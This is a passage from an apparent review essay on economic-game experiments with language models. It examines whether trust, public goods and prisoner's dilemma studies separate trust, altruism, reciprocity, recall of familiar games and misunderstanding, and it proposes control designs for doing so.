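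Arm C has a similar problem. In the trust game, the receiver holds money that the sender gave up, so handing some over is giving it back. In arm C, the receiver's money comes from the experimenter, so handing some over is a gift. Many people would presumably feel more obliged to give back than to give, even if they knew nothing about the sender's intentions. The forced version of the trust game is a better control in this respect because it keeps the sequence of moves and removes only the sender's alternative to sending money.

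When the same people play every game, one game can influence how they play the next. Students who played the giving games before the trust game sent 37 units on average, and those who played the trust game first sent 52. That 15-unit gap is large compared with the differences the controls are supposed to measure. Cox avoided this problem by using different people in each arm, but with that design an experimenter can compare only averages and can't tell which senders were trusting.

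## Do trust games separate the two in language models?

A language model can play each arm of Cox's design in a fresh call, which avoids the order effects seen in people. But most trust-game studies of language models have run only the ordinary game, and those with a control have applied it only to the sender.

### GPT-4 as a sender

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* They tested GPT-4, four other OpenAI models, and the Llama 2 and Vicuna families. Each model played the roles of 53 invented people, whose names, jobs and backgrounds GPT-4 had written. They ran the trust game, with $10 for the sender, and a dictator game that works like Cox's arm B.

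GPT-4 sent an average of $6.90 in the trust game and $6.30 in the dictator game, where the recipient could return nothing. That is a drop of 9%, about a quarter of the 39% drop among Cox's human senders. Xie and colleagues interpret the difference as human-like anticipation of a return, but it is barely significant (p = 0.05 in a one-tailed test, so about 0.10 in a two-tailed one). The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 showed no such difference.

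GPT-4 sent $0.55 more than usual to a receiver described as a woman and $0.21 less to one described as a man. This $0.76 gap is larger than the $0.60 gap between the two games.

Xie and colleagues count a model as showing trust if it sends a positive amount it can afford and its written reasoning makes sense of that amount. This is a weaker test than Cox's. One GPT-4 persona said it sent $10 partly because it believed in the other player's goodness and partly because it wanted to add something to someone else's life. The second reason would apply just as well in the dictator game. Written reasoning may also not reflect what determined the choice, as *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), a study of self-recognition in a repeated public goods game, points out.

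Xie and colleagues also controlled for risk. In one pair of games, the persona could take a fixed sum or a 46% chance of something better. When the chance depended on another player, 72% of GPT-4's personas took it, but only 21% did when it was a plain gamble. The figures for people were 54% and 29%. Since the odds were equal, willingness to take risks can't explain the gap. Altruism might explain it, because in their description the gamble has no second player who could benefit.

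Xie and colleagues' other pair of games avoids this problem. It follows Bohnet and Zeckhauser's design, in which a second player gets the same payoffs whether a person or a random draw decides the outcome. Xie and colleagues use these games to show that GPT-4 takes the risky option more often as the odds improve. Comparing the two games at equal odds would also show whether GPT-4 chooses differently when a person decides.

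*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) also reports that simulated senders gave notably more in the trust game than in the dictator game. In *A Turing Test*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play each role in several games 30 times. GPT-4 usually invested about half its money in the trust game and split the money equally in the dictator game. However, the two amounts aren't comparable, and the dictator game can't serve as a control, because it didn't triple the money given as the trust game did.

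Mei and colleagues conclude that the models act as if they were maximizing the average of their own and their partner's payoffs. Such a player would send everything in the trust game, since each dollar sent adds two dollars to the total, but GPT-4 usually sent half. As a receiver, such a player would have no preference about how much to return, because returning money doesn't change the total. This conclusion therefore doesn't explain the models' behavior as receivers.

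### Ten rounds with a predictable receiver

In the experiment described earlier, Li and colleagues instructed the sender to be helpful, to maximize profit or to seek risk. The receiver was a program that returned nothing, half or all of the tripled amount in each of ten rounds. They report each model's earnings as a share of the maximum possible, so we can estimate how much it sent. A model that sends a total of S dollars to a receiver that returns half ends with 100 + 0.5S dollars. DeepSeek-R1, told to maximize profit, earned 90% of the possible $150, or $135, so it must have sent about $70.

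| Total sent out of $100 | Receiver returns nothing | Returns half | Returns everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, maximize profit | $7 | $70 | $63 |
| o3-mini, maximize profit | $0 | $0 | $10 |
| DeepSeek-R1, be helpful | $8 | $91 | $85 |
| o3-mini, be helpful | $8 | $94 | $94 |
| DeepSeek-R1, seek risk | $43 | $97 | $97 |
| o3-mini, seek risk | $100 | $100 | $100 |

When o3-mini had to maximize profit, it gave up most of the $200 it could have gained from a receiver who returned everything. The models' reasoning suggests an explanation other than extreme distrust. In one transcript, o1-mini, which behaved much like o3-mini under this instruction, called the game "one-shot" and concluded that the receiver would keep everything. DeepSeek-R1 considered sending a small amount first to see what came back, which makes sense only if more rounds follow. The two models understood the game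 differently, and a researcher who looked only at the amounts sent would mistake this for a difference in trust.

The results for helpful senders are more informative about altruism. A receiver who returns nothing still gains three dollars from each dollar sent, so a sender who cared only about the receiver's earnings would have kept sending, but both models almost stopped. Their sending therefore depended on getting something back, even though they were instructed to be helpful. They may have been protecting their own money or refusing to reward a selfish partner, and this design can't distinguish between those motives.

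In earlier experiments with GPT models, Li and colleagues varied what the sender knew about the length of the game. Some senders knew how many rounds remained, some had no information, and others read that the game might end at any point with some probability. Neither this variation nor hiding the receiver's average return significantly changed the amounts sent. The second result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the amount sent measures trust in a particular receiver, because the average return was the sender's main evidence about that receiver.

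None of these games was one-shot, so strategic cooperation remains a possible motive. The same applies to the seven-round game in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, where both sending and returning rose steadily. The paper attributes the rise to growing trust, but players with more rounds ahead also have a selfish reason to encourage each other to cooperate.

### Whether different measures of trust agree

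In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) measured trust in three ways. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, each in conversation with a copy of itself.

- A questionnaire with 18 items, designed for human couples, asked the model how dependable and predictable its partner was and how much faith it had in it.
- In 36 investment games, the model chose how much of $10, $1,000 or $100,000 to invest with its partner.
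- In a persuasion test, the partner argued against the model's usual answer to a question, and the researchers recorded whether the model changed its answer.

Before each measurement, they tried to build trust through friendly conversation, a prewritten dialogue or a system prompt describing an existing relationship. They tested 24 variants in all. They then checked whether the methods that raised one measure also raised the others.

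Measures of the same type agreed well, but correlations between types ranged from weak to strongly negative. Friendly conversation made GPT-4o report much more faith in its partner but hardly changed its investments. All the methods made models easier to persuade, but some reduced DeepSeek's investment when the stakes were high.

Part of the disagreement may come from how much room each score had to rise. Without any trust-building, GPT-4o already invested about 79% of a $10 budget, while Gemini invested 58%, and only 33% of a $100,000 budget. Buyl and colleagues also suspect that models give flattering answers to the questionnaire. A model that changes its mind after an argument isn't showing trust in the sense used here, because it doesn't depend on anything its partner does next. The investment score is closer to that sense, but it pools different games, so it can't show whether a model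 invested out of altruism or because it expected a return.

Researchers can also ask models what they expect receivers to do. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) did this with 20 models in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*. Each model was shown five earlier exchanges and predicted what fraction of the tripled money the next receiver would return. A computer used that prediction to generate five new exchanges, which the model saw in a fresh call. After up to 30 repetitions, the answers no longer depended on the starting examples. In theory, the answers then reflect the model's prior expectation, because each call passes on only a little evidence.

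In human experiments, receivers return an average of 37.2% of the tripled amount. A sender breaks even if the receiver returns one third, so at 37.2% she would gain about 12 cents per dollar sent. GPT-4.1's expectations came closest to the human distribution, while those of Grok-4.1-Fast and GPT-5.2 were lower. Small differences in expectation near one third could decide whether a profit-seeking model sends everything or nothing.

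Stated expectations can also be incoherent. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025), which compares agents' stated beliefs with the amounts they send, includes an explanation in which a receiver who gets $3 returns $5, which the rules don't allow. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) asks for choices and beliefs in the same response, which could lead a model to adjust one to fit the other. Asking for them in separate calls avoids this.

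### A random device with the same record

*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) reports the most thorough test of senders. The researchers wanted to find out whether what a model reads about AI users changes how it treats people. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on invented articles, reports and forum threads, and called the resulting models prosocial and antisocial. The prosocial model's documents portrayed users as mostly trying to help others, and the antisocial model's documents portrayed them as mostly exploiting others.

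Each model then decided how much of $10 to send. In a separate call, it stated how much it would expect back if it sent all $10. Some prompts included a record of ten earlier exchanges in which the partner had returned a lot (generous) or very little (exploitative). In another version, a random device with the same record determined how much was returned, and the other player still kept the rest.

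| Partner's record, and who decides the return | Prosocial model sends | Antisocial model sends |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, a person | $8.60 | $7.30 |
| Generous, an AI-assistant user | $8.60 | $3.70 |
| Generous, a device | $8.90 | $9.00 |
| Exploitative, a person | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| Exploitative, a device | $5.40 | $7.19 |

When the record showed exploitative returns, the antisocial model sent about $7 more to the device than to the person. General altruism doesn't explain the gap, because another player keeps the unreturned money in both cases. Risk preference explains it only if the model saw the two bets differently, which it may have. It could have treated ten poor returns from a person as evidence of his character but ten from a random device as bad luck, and so expected more from the device. The experiment couldn't rule this out because the prompt gave a record of past returns instead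 of the odds.

When an AI-assistant user had a generous record, both models predicted about $15 back from $10, so a sender who wanted money should have sent everything. But the antisocial model sent less than half as much as the prosocial one. It may have given less weight to that user's earnings, or its choice may not have depended on its stated prediction.

A dictator game used as a control gives some support to the first explanation, since prosocial models also gave more to AI-assistant users when those users could not give anything back. But the amount the antisocial models gave varied considerably between training runs.

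Kumar and colleagues found another gap between expectations and choices in OLMo-3.1-32B, a second open model. Given no record of an unfamiliar person, its prosocial version sent them $3.40 and its antisocial version sent $1.10, although the prosocial version expected slightly less back ($12.60 against $13.20).

After three exploitative exchanges, both versions of Qwen sent nothing, but after ten, the prosocial version sent $4.30. This is strange, because more evidence of exploitation should not make a partner seem more trustworthy. The long list of past transfers may have led the model to continue the pattern.

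### The missing receiver control

We have found no study that runs all three of Cox's arms on language models, though one may exist. The next table compares the controls in the six studies covered in most detail here.

| Study | Sender control | Receiver control | Risk control | Stated beliefs | One-shot game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues | Not matched | No | Not matched | No | Yes |
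| Xie and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | In words | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | No | No | No | No | No |
| Buyl and colleagues | Games pooled | No | Games pooled | Questionnaire | Yes, after a conversation |
| Yan and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, after one example |
| Kumar and colleagues | Yes | No | Same record, odds not stated | Yes | Yes |

None of the six has a receiver control, so they provide much less evidence about reciprocity than about trust. In Mei and colleagues' experiment, the models always returned some money. That fits reciprocity, but it also fits altruism or a dislike of unequal outcomes. Leng and Yuan (2023), in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, describe most of their eight models as showing patterns "consistent with direct and indirect reciprocity". Arm C tests whether such a pattern depends on the partner's choice or only on the money that choice produced.

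Yan and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 one earlier exchange and then tested it as a receiver. They predicted its returns with a formula that combines that exchange with a prior expectation about how much receivers return. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.119 when the prior came from GPT-4.1's own expectations, slightly lower than the 0.127 when it came from human data. The error was 0.161 when the prior treated every return rate as equally likely. If GPT-4.1 returns about what it thinks receivers usually return, it may be following a custom and not repaying anyone.

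*HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) checks whether AI agents show the same directional effects as the participants in the 1995 experiment. Matching those effects wouldn't settle the question, because an agent could match them perfectly without revealing why it, or a person, returns money.

### A complete test with reset queries

Suppose both players start with $10, and receivers return either two thirds of what they get or nothing. In the prompt, the experimenter tells the sender that 60 of 100 receivers returned two thirds, and that its partner is one of the 100, picked at random. The experimenter can make this true by collecting the receivers' decisions first. If the sender sends a dollar, the receiver gets $3, and the sender has a 60% chance of getting $2 back, which averages $1.20.

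In the matching lottery, a computer returns two thirds with a probability of 60%, and the other player keeps the rest. The odds and both players' possible payoffs are the same, so the only difference is that the computer decides instead of the other player. Unlike in Kumar and colleagues' test, the sender doesn't have to infer the odds from a record.

Another version lowers the number of generous receivers from 60 to 20, so each dollar sent returns 40 cents on average. In a fourth, the receiver cannot return anything, as in Cox's arm B. A fifth keeps the computer's lottery but removes the other player, so any money not returned goes to nobody.

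For the receiver, each query describes the same holdings, $25 for him and $5 for the other player, but a different history. In the first, the other player chose to pass $5. In the second, a computer forced her to pass it. In the third, the experimenter gave them these amounts and nobody passed anything, as in arm C.

The wording must stay the same across versions, but it varies in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026). Its prompts call the players "Investor" and "Banker", and the Banker decides how much to return after an investment of $50. Only the Banker's prompt says that each player's goal is to earn more. It also describes the money as an investment to settle, which suggests that the Banker owes the Investor something. Neutral labels and the same statement of the goal in both prompts would be better.

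*Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) uses several neutral rewordings of each dictator-game prompt to get more reliable results. An experimenter could write ten rewordings of the whole test and ask each question 20 times. With eight situations, that makes 1,600 calls for each model and type of partner. She could then calculate each difference for every wording and base its margin of error on how much it varies across the ten wordings.

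### An invented set of results

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the margin of error on each difference is $0.80.

| Situation | Average sent or returned (invented) |
|---|---|
| **Sender, with $10** | |
| No return is possible | $3.00 |
| 20% chance of a return, a person decides | $3.40 |
| 60% chance, a person decides | $7.50 |
| 60% chance, a computer decides, the other player keeps the rest | $7.30 |
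| 60% chance, a computer decides, there is no other player | $4.60 |
| **Receiver, with $25 against $5** | |
| The other player chose to pass $5 | $10.00 |
| A computer forced the other player to pass $5 | $9.80 |
| The experimenter assigned both amounts | $6.00 |

This model sends $3.00 when it can't get anything back, which is evidence of altruism. In the lottery, it sends $2.70 more if another player keeps the rest than if nobody does, so someone else's earnings also seem to affect how much it sends.

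Raising the chance of a return from 20% to 60% increases the amount the model sends by $4.10. Sending more when it expects more back fits trust in the behavioral sense. But the model sends almost the same amount when a computer decides at the same odds. It treats sending as a bet with good odds, and whether a person controls the outcome makes no detectable difference. Sending much less to the person than to the computer would have suggested betrayal aversion, and sending much more, a preference for relying on people.

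The receiver returns $4.00 more when the other player chose to pass money than when the experimenter assigned the amounts. Under Cox's original comparison, this would be evidence of reciprocity. But the receiver returns nearly as much when a computer forced the transfer, so the other player's choice explains at most a small part of the difference. The model seems to treat giving money back differently from giving it away. A difference of several dollars between the chosen and forced transfers would have been much better evidence of reciprocity.

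A return of $10 also makes the payoffs equal. To test whether this explains the model's choice, the experimenter can repeat the receiver's questions for transfers of $2 and $10 and check whether the model again returns twice the transfer.

### People, other models and copies

The partner's identity can change several motives at once. Xie and colleagues found that most of their models sent more to humans than to other AI agents. Vicuna-33b sent $0.40 more than usual to humans and $0.84 less to agents. The smaller amount sent to agents could reflect lower expected returns or less concern for their payoffs. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) makes a similar distinction for senders who know the receiver's political party. They may feel differently about a receiver from their own party and may also expect a larger return.

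Running the test above with the same stated odds for each type of partner can separate these explanations. If the model still sends more to humans, a difference in expected returns is no longer a good explanation, provided that the model believes the odds. If the gap also appears when no return is possible, altruism is the more likely explanation.

A model playing a copy of itself may have another reason to cooperate, which is easiest to see in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The model might reason that its copy has the same weights and prompt and will probably make the same choice. Let q be the probability that the two choices match. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating earns 3q points on average, and defecting earns q + 5(1 − q). Cooperating is better if q is above 5/7, or about 71%.

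The reason to cooperate with a copy is that a player expects the copy's choice to be similar to her own. This isn't trust, because expecting the copy to cooperate is not enough to justify cooperating. A selfish player who is sure that her partner will cooperate still does better by defecting. It isn't reciprocity either, because the copy hasn't done anything yet to reward.

Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. The model's answer doesn't cause the copy's answer, so a player who considers only the effects of her choice will defect, while one who treats her choice as evidence of what the copy will do may cooperate.

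Copies with the same weights can also give different answers. If a model cooperates in 70% of calls and each call involves a separate random draw, its copy will cooperate 70% of the time whichever answer the model gives. Someone who already knows that rate can't predict one copy's answer any better by seeing the other's.

An experimenter can test for this reasoning by telling the model in one prompt that its partner cooperates in 90% of games, whatever the model does, and in another that its partner is a copy and their choices match in 90% of games. In the first case, cooperating earns 2.7 points on average and defecting earns 4.6. In the second, a player who reasons from similarity expects 2.7 points from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. A selfish player who reasons this way would defect in the first case and cooperate in the second, whereas a player who wants to repay expected cooperation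 would have a reason to cooperate in both.

In the trust game, the sender and receiver face different choices, so a copy of the sender playing as receiver can't make the same move. The sender can still predict how much the copy will return from what it would return in that role. If it sends money because of that prediction, it relies on another's choice, but the prediction is based on its own policy and not on anything the partner has done.

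Copies might also care about their combined earnings. If the sender passes s and the receiver returns r, they end with an average of

[(10 − s + r) + (10 + 3s − r)]/2 = 10 + s.

When a model plays a copy of itself, the amount returned doesn't change the two players' average payoff. A model that aims for a high average payoff across its copies will therefore send all $10 even if it predicts no return, and as a receiver it has no reason to prefer one return to another. Sending the full $10 to a copy in the dictator game, but much less to a person or a different model, would fit this goal better than trust.

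A model may also cooperate with a copy of itself for reasons unrelated to the partner being a copy. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* considers Kantian moral preferences, which favor the choice that would work best if everyone made it. A player with these preferences would also cooperate with a stranger, so the experimenter needs to compare how the model treats a copy with how it treats a different model that has the same stated record of cooperation.

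## Do an AI agent's choices show a disposition or a familiar script?

Control games can distinguish between a player's possible motives only if the player is responding to the payoffs. A language model might instead be reacting to the word "cooperate", or repeating what people usually write about a famous game. If a model cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, there are at least four possible explanations.

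- It has a stable disposition to give up some of its own payoff for the other player, and would do so in any game with the same structure.
- It is complying with the prompt, which seemed to ask for cooperation.
- It has recognized the game and is recalling what usually happens in texts about it.
- It has misunderstood the payoffs, and would choose differently if it worked them out correctly.

Each explanation predicts a different reaction when a researcher changes the game.

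| | New names for the game and its options | Cooperation costs more | Instructions reworded | All payoffs multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition | No change | Less cooperation | Little change if the meaning stays the same | No change if its goals are fixed |
| Compliance | Change only if the names hint at what the user wants | Change only if the prompt sets a goal about payoffs | Large change if the apparent goal changes | No change |
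| Recall | Large change | No change while the game is recognizable | Large change if the new wording hides the game | No change |
| Misunderstanding | Little change | Erratic change or none | Change if the new wording explains the payoffs better | Change if the new numbers are easier or harder to handle |

To see why the last column holds, suppose a player values each of the other player's points at 0.4 of her own. With the usual payoffs, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2 to her and defecting is worth 5, so she defects. Multiplying the payoffs by ten changes these values to 42 and 50, and she still defects. This may seem surprising, since people often take large sums more seriously.

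The explanations can also overlap. A model may recognize a game, for example, and then give the answer it takes the user to want.

### Changing the names

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had copies of four open models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In the prompt, they named the game, stated that mutual defection is its equilibrium, and told each model to maximize its own total payoff. They then changed the prompt one step at a time. The table shows how often one of the two players cooperated.

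| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equilibrium not stated | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Game not named | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Payoffs rescaled as well | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Options renamed "Circle" and "Square" | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models cooperated almost every time when the options were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", but about half the time or less when the options had other names. Neither a disposition to help the other player nor a plan to earn more in later rounds should depend on what the options are called. Llama-3-8B's choices depended on the game's title. It almost always defected when the game was called the "Prisoner's Dilemma", but cooperated in half the rounds when the same payoffs appeared under a neutral title.

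Recall fits these results best, but we can't use it to predict which way a model will go. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that models retrieve the published solutions of well-known games, and so should play them as standard theory prescribes. In the prisoner's dilemma, the most famous of these games, that means defecting. Yet three of the four models always cooperated in it, even with the solution printed in the prompt. Texts about this game also praise mutual cooperation, so recall can explain either choice after the fact. Teo reports no experiment but proposes a sensible test, which is to paraphrase a game and see whether the answers change.

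Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested models on 48 randomly generated games whose options had neutral names. In the six games that were social dilemmas, the three larger models cooperated in 0% to 39% of rounds. Across all 48 games, Qwen2.5-72B's play came close to an equilibrium in 42% and Llama-3-70B's in none, so low cooperation without familiar wording doesn't mean that the models were careful, selfish players.

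Other models cooperate without the familiar words. The five that Pal and colleagues tested did so when the options were labeled L and R. Those models could have recognized the textbook payoffs, but several also cooperated when the payoffs were less familiar. Dependence on familiar words may therefore be specific to certain models, so researchers need to check for it in each one.

Compliance clearly explains part of what models do, since one added sentence could turn most of Pal and colleagues' models into constant defectors. It explains the cooperation in the table above less convincingly, because the prompt told the models to maximize their own payoffs. But the models that cooperated may still have been following that instruction, since mutual cooperation over many rounds earns more than mutual defection.

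### Changing the stakes and the language

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Huynh, Duy-Minh and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,800 ten-round prisoner's dilemma games played by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large in five languages, with the options called A and B. The payoffs were penalties that the players had to keep low. Both players got 2 if they cooperated and 6 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator got 10. The experimenters multiplied these penalties by 0.1, 1 or 10.

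A classifier then matched each player's moves to one of four strategies. The share of players who always defected fell from about 39% at the lowest stakes to 18% at the highest. GPT-4o's share fell from about 49% to 21%, while Mistral Large's hardly changed.

Neither fixed goals nor recall of a known game predicts this fall. The models may have treated penalties such as 0.2 and 0.6 as too small to matter. Huynh and colleagues suggest that models have picked up cooperative habits from human text and from training that rewards helpful answers, and that these habits show more when penalties are large. Their experiment didn't test either explanation.

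They also compare the results with an evolutionary model in which the share of players who always defect rises to about 97% at the highest stakes. Players in that model copy whoever earns more, and do so more reliably when the difference in earnings is larger. The model therefore predicts how strategies spread through a population, and doesn't imply that a rational individual would defect more often when the stakes rise.

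Three smaller open models played 30-round games with the stakes multiplied by 0.01 to 1,000. They generally cooperated most at multipliers of 1 and 10, so higher stakes didn't always bring more cooperation. Qwen3 8B cooperated about a quarter of the time at low stakes, rose to about two thirds as the stakes increased, then fell partway back at the highest stakes.

The language of the prompt also affected cooperation. Among the smaller models, 34% of players always defected in Arabic and 10% in Vietnamese. The range was narrower among the larger models, from 30% in Arabic to 22% in English. Native speakers had translated the prompts and checked that the numbers and meaning stayed the same. A disposition that depended only on payoffs wouldn't vary like this, so a researcher who tests a model in English can't assume that it will cooperate as much in Arabic.

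The experimenters gave every player a "cooperative" or "selfish" personality, so these shares don't show how often the models cooperate without one. The statistical tests treat the two players in a game as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

Changing the cost of cooperation gives better evidence of a disposition than changing the scale. In Pal and colleagues' games, GPT-5 and Gemini cooperated less as the cost rose, as we would expect from players who weigh payoffs. But if a player doesn't respond to a change in payoffs, that doesn't show it is following a script. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* reports that people contributed no more when each contribution did more good.

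### Reasoning before answering

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. In two studies from 2025, reasoning models mostly cooperated less than models that answer directly.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models from three companies in 100 trials each of a one-shot public goods game. Each of the game's four players contributed either everything or nothing.

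| Company | Answers directly | Contributed | Reasons first | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 96 | o1 | 20 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2 |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 23 | R1 | 0 |

The models in each pair may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o itself work through the decision in steps. With 15 steps, its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33%. The rate fell by a similar amount when they had GPT-4o reconsider its first answer.

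A stable disposition should not change that much after a little thought. GPT-4o may have misjudged the payoffs when it answered immediately, then worked out while reasoning that keeping the money earned more. But GPT-4o also wrote the reasoning steps, and in Li and Shirado's example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". That step adds a goal to the calculation, so some of the drop in cooperation could come from GPT-4o following its own plan.

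In repeated games, groups of four o1 agents earned an average of 740 points over ten rounds, while groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free riding on its contributions, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a 15-round public goods game with seven copies of the same model. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group whose members could not. On average, the four models that answered directly contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens, and the reasoning models contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed least, giving 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of its choices.

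The claim in the paper's subtitle that reasoning models "become free-riders" is overstated. The average contribution of OpenAI's o3-mini rose with its reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens at the lowest of three levels to 11.1 at the middle level and 12.6 at the highest, though the last figure comes from a single run. At the middle level, o3-mini never gave 5 tokens or fewer.

The prompts set no goal, so the models had to supply one. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximize its own payoff. Llama-3.3-70B also mentioned its own payoff, but wrote that large contributions would raise the project's earnings and might influence how other agents rewarded or punished it. Llama's explanation suggests strategic cooperation more than generosity. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn against treating such behavior as evidence of intent.

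Downes and colleagues suggest that better reasoning moves a model toward whatever the stated payoffs reward. That fits most of these results, because in both games an agent that contributes less keeps more in the short term. A better test would be a game in which contributing earns the contributor the most. If the suggestion is right, reasoning models should contribute more than the others in that game.

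### Misunderstanding in models and people

When a model answers with a single word, its choice may have little to do with the payoffs. In *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) gave three small models 121 one-shot games that varied two of the four payoffs. When Llama-3.1-8B had to answer immediately, it seemed to cooperate almost at random. When the researchers had it reason through each game first and used a second model to discard answers with faulty logic, it cooperated 40% of the time, compared with 48% for people, and in much the same games as people did.

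The filtered answers show that the model can respond to payoffs as people do, but not how an agent based on it would behave, since nobody would discard the agent's mistakes.

People misunderstand these games too. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016), people played with computers, which gain nothing from a contribution. Many still gave more when the computers gave more. Neither concern for the other players' earnings nor a wish to reward them can explain this. These participants would have looked like conditional cooperators in an ordinary experiment, although some may have been confused and others following a habit of doing what others do.

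Researchers disagree about how many people are confused. In a later paper, *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, participants had to pass a quiz about the payoffs before playing. The paper reports that only 2.5% of participants in one experiment and 4% in another misunderstood the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74% of participants in the second experiment got the 2016 study's comprehension question wrong after passing the quiz.

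The estimate evidently depends heavily on the question asked. Someone can calculate what she would earn from four given contributions without noticing that she always earns the most by contributing nothing. Asking people whether they understood is probably even less reliable.

Misunderstanding could also explain why contributions fall when people play repeatedly. Conditional cooperators might be reacting to free riders, or confused players might be learning from their earnings that contributing costs them money. Most experiments show players both the others' contributions and their own earnings, so either explanation fits. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) reports an experiment with 616 people in Switzerland that separated the two kinds of information, and it favors learning as the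 main explanation.

To use the computer control with a language model, the experimenter only has to tell it that the other players are programs and that nobody receives the points they earn. If the model contributes as much as before, concern for others is a poor explanation for its contributions. The experimenter can also ask it, in separate calls, to calculate payoffs and identify the contribution that would earn it the most. Wrong answers would suggest misunderstanding, but correct ones wouldn't rule out misunderstanding, because the model may not do the same calculation when it chooses a contribution.

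### What happens inside Llama-3-8B

People often attribute language models' cooperativeness to the later stages of training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and be helpful. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos looked for the origin of this cooperativeness inside Llama-3-8B. The model processes a prompt through 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, each of which modifies the previous layer's output. The researchers used the logit lens, a method that estimates what the model would answer if it stopped after a given layer.

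The instruction-tuned version was given a prisoner's dilemma with a made-up history in which both players had kept defecting. Up to layer 23, "Defect" was the more likely answer. The probability of "Cooperate" then rose to 95% at layer 30 and fell to 39% at the final layer. This late rise did not appear when the options were "Circle" and "Square", which again suggests that the model was reacting to the words.

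In Meta's base version of the model, which has no instruction tuning, the probability of cooperating passed 60% by layer 13, reached about 99% at layers 27 and 28, and never came back down. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the cooperative tendency came from the original training on text and that instruction tuning restrained it.

This evidence covers one pair of models and one game, and it comes from an older set of prompts. When the researchers replaced those prompts in their tests of the instruction-tuned version, its peak rose from about 80% to 95%, so the exact figures for the base version are uncertain too. The difference between the two versions is large enough that the prompts probably don't explain it, but other models may have become cooperative in a different way.

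The paper also claims that the size of the final correction matches how three models play when they reason first. Its own results don't fit this claim. Llama-3-70B had the smallest correction, so it should have cooperated most, but it defected almost every time when it reasoned first.

### The argument from missing stakes

Downes and colleagues argue that even a stable policy might not count as cooperation if the model has nothing to gain or lose.

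1. Cooperating is a problem only for someone who could do better for herself by acting against the group.
2. Only a party with interests of its own can be in that position.
3. A language model learns to predict text. It can predict how a quarrel over a fishery will end without gaining or losing any fish, so this training gives it no interests in the events it describes.
4. A language model playing a game therefore has no interests in the outcome.
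5. Its choices may look like cooperation or defection, but they aren't either in the sense of the first premise.

The argument for the third premise is a comparison between social life and chess. A record of a chess game contains the moves that decided the result. A story about two business partners usually describes what they did, but not what each would have earned by acting differently, so a model can't easily learn the payoffs from it.

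The most obvious objection is that developers also train models with rewards. Downes and colleagues reply that these rewards give a model interests only as an assistant, not as the fisher or miner it plays in a simulation. This reply works less well for an agent whose developers reward it for the results of its own negotiations than for a chatbot playing a role, and Downes and colleagues themselves recommend training agents in mixed-motive games.

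Another objection is that people free ride in experiments even when the stakes are trivial. The reply is that people bring a lifetime of competing for resources and protecting their reputations into the laboratory. A number in a prompt has no such history, and on this view it counts as a stake only if it carries over and limits what the agent can do later. The withdrawal experiment tested this idea, but its game contained no real dilemma.

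The argument depends mainly on the first two premises, which tie cooperation to a player's own interests. We can instead define cooperation by how a policy affects payoffs, whoever receives them. Suppose two companies use AI agents to negotiate deliveries. One agent offers good terms until the other side breaks an agreement, then offers worse terms for a month. The agent may not feel or want anything, but its policy is stable, the other company can predict it, and breaking an agreement costs that company money. The companies also have conflicting interests, even if their agents have none.

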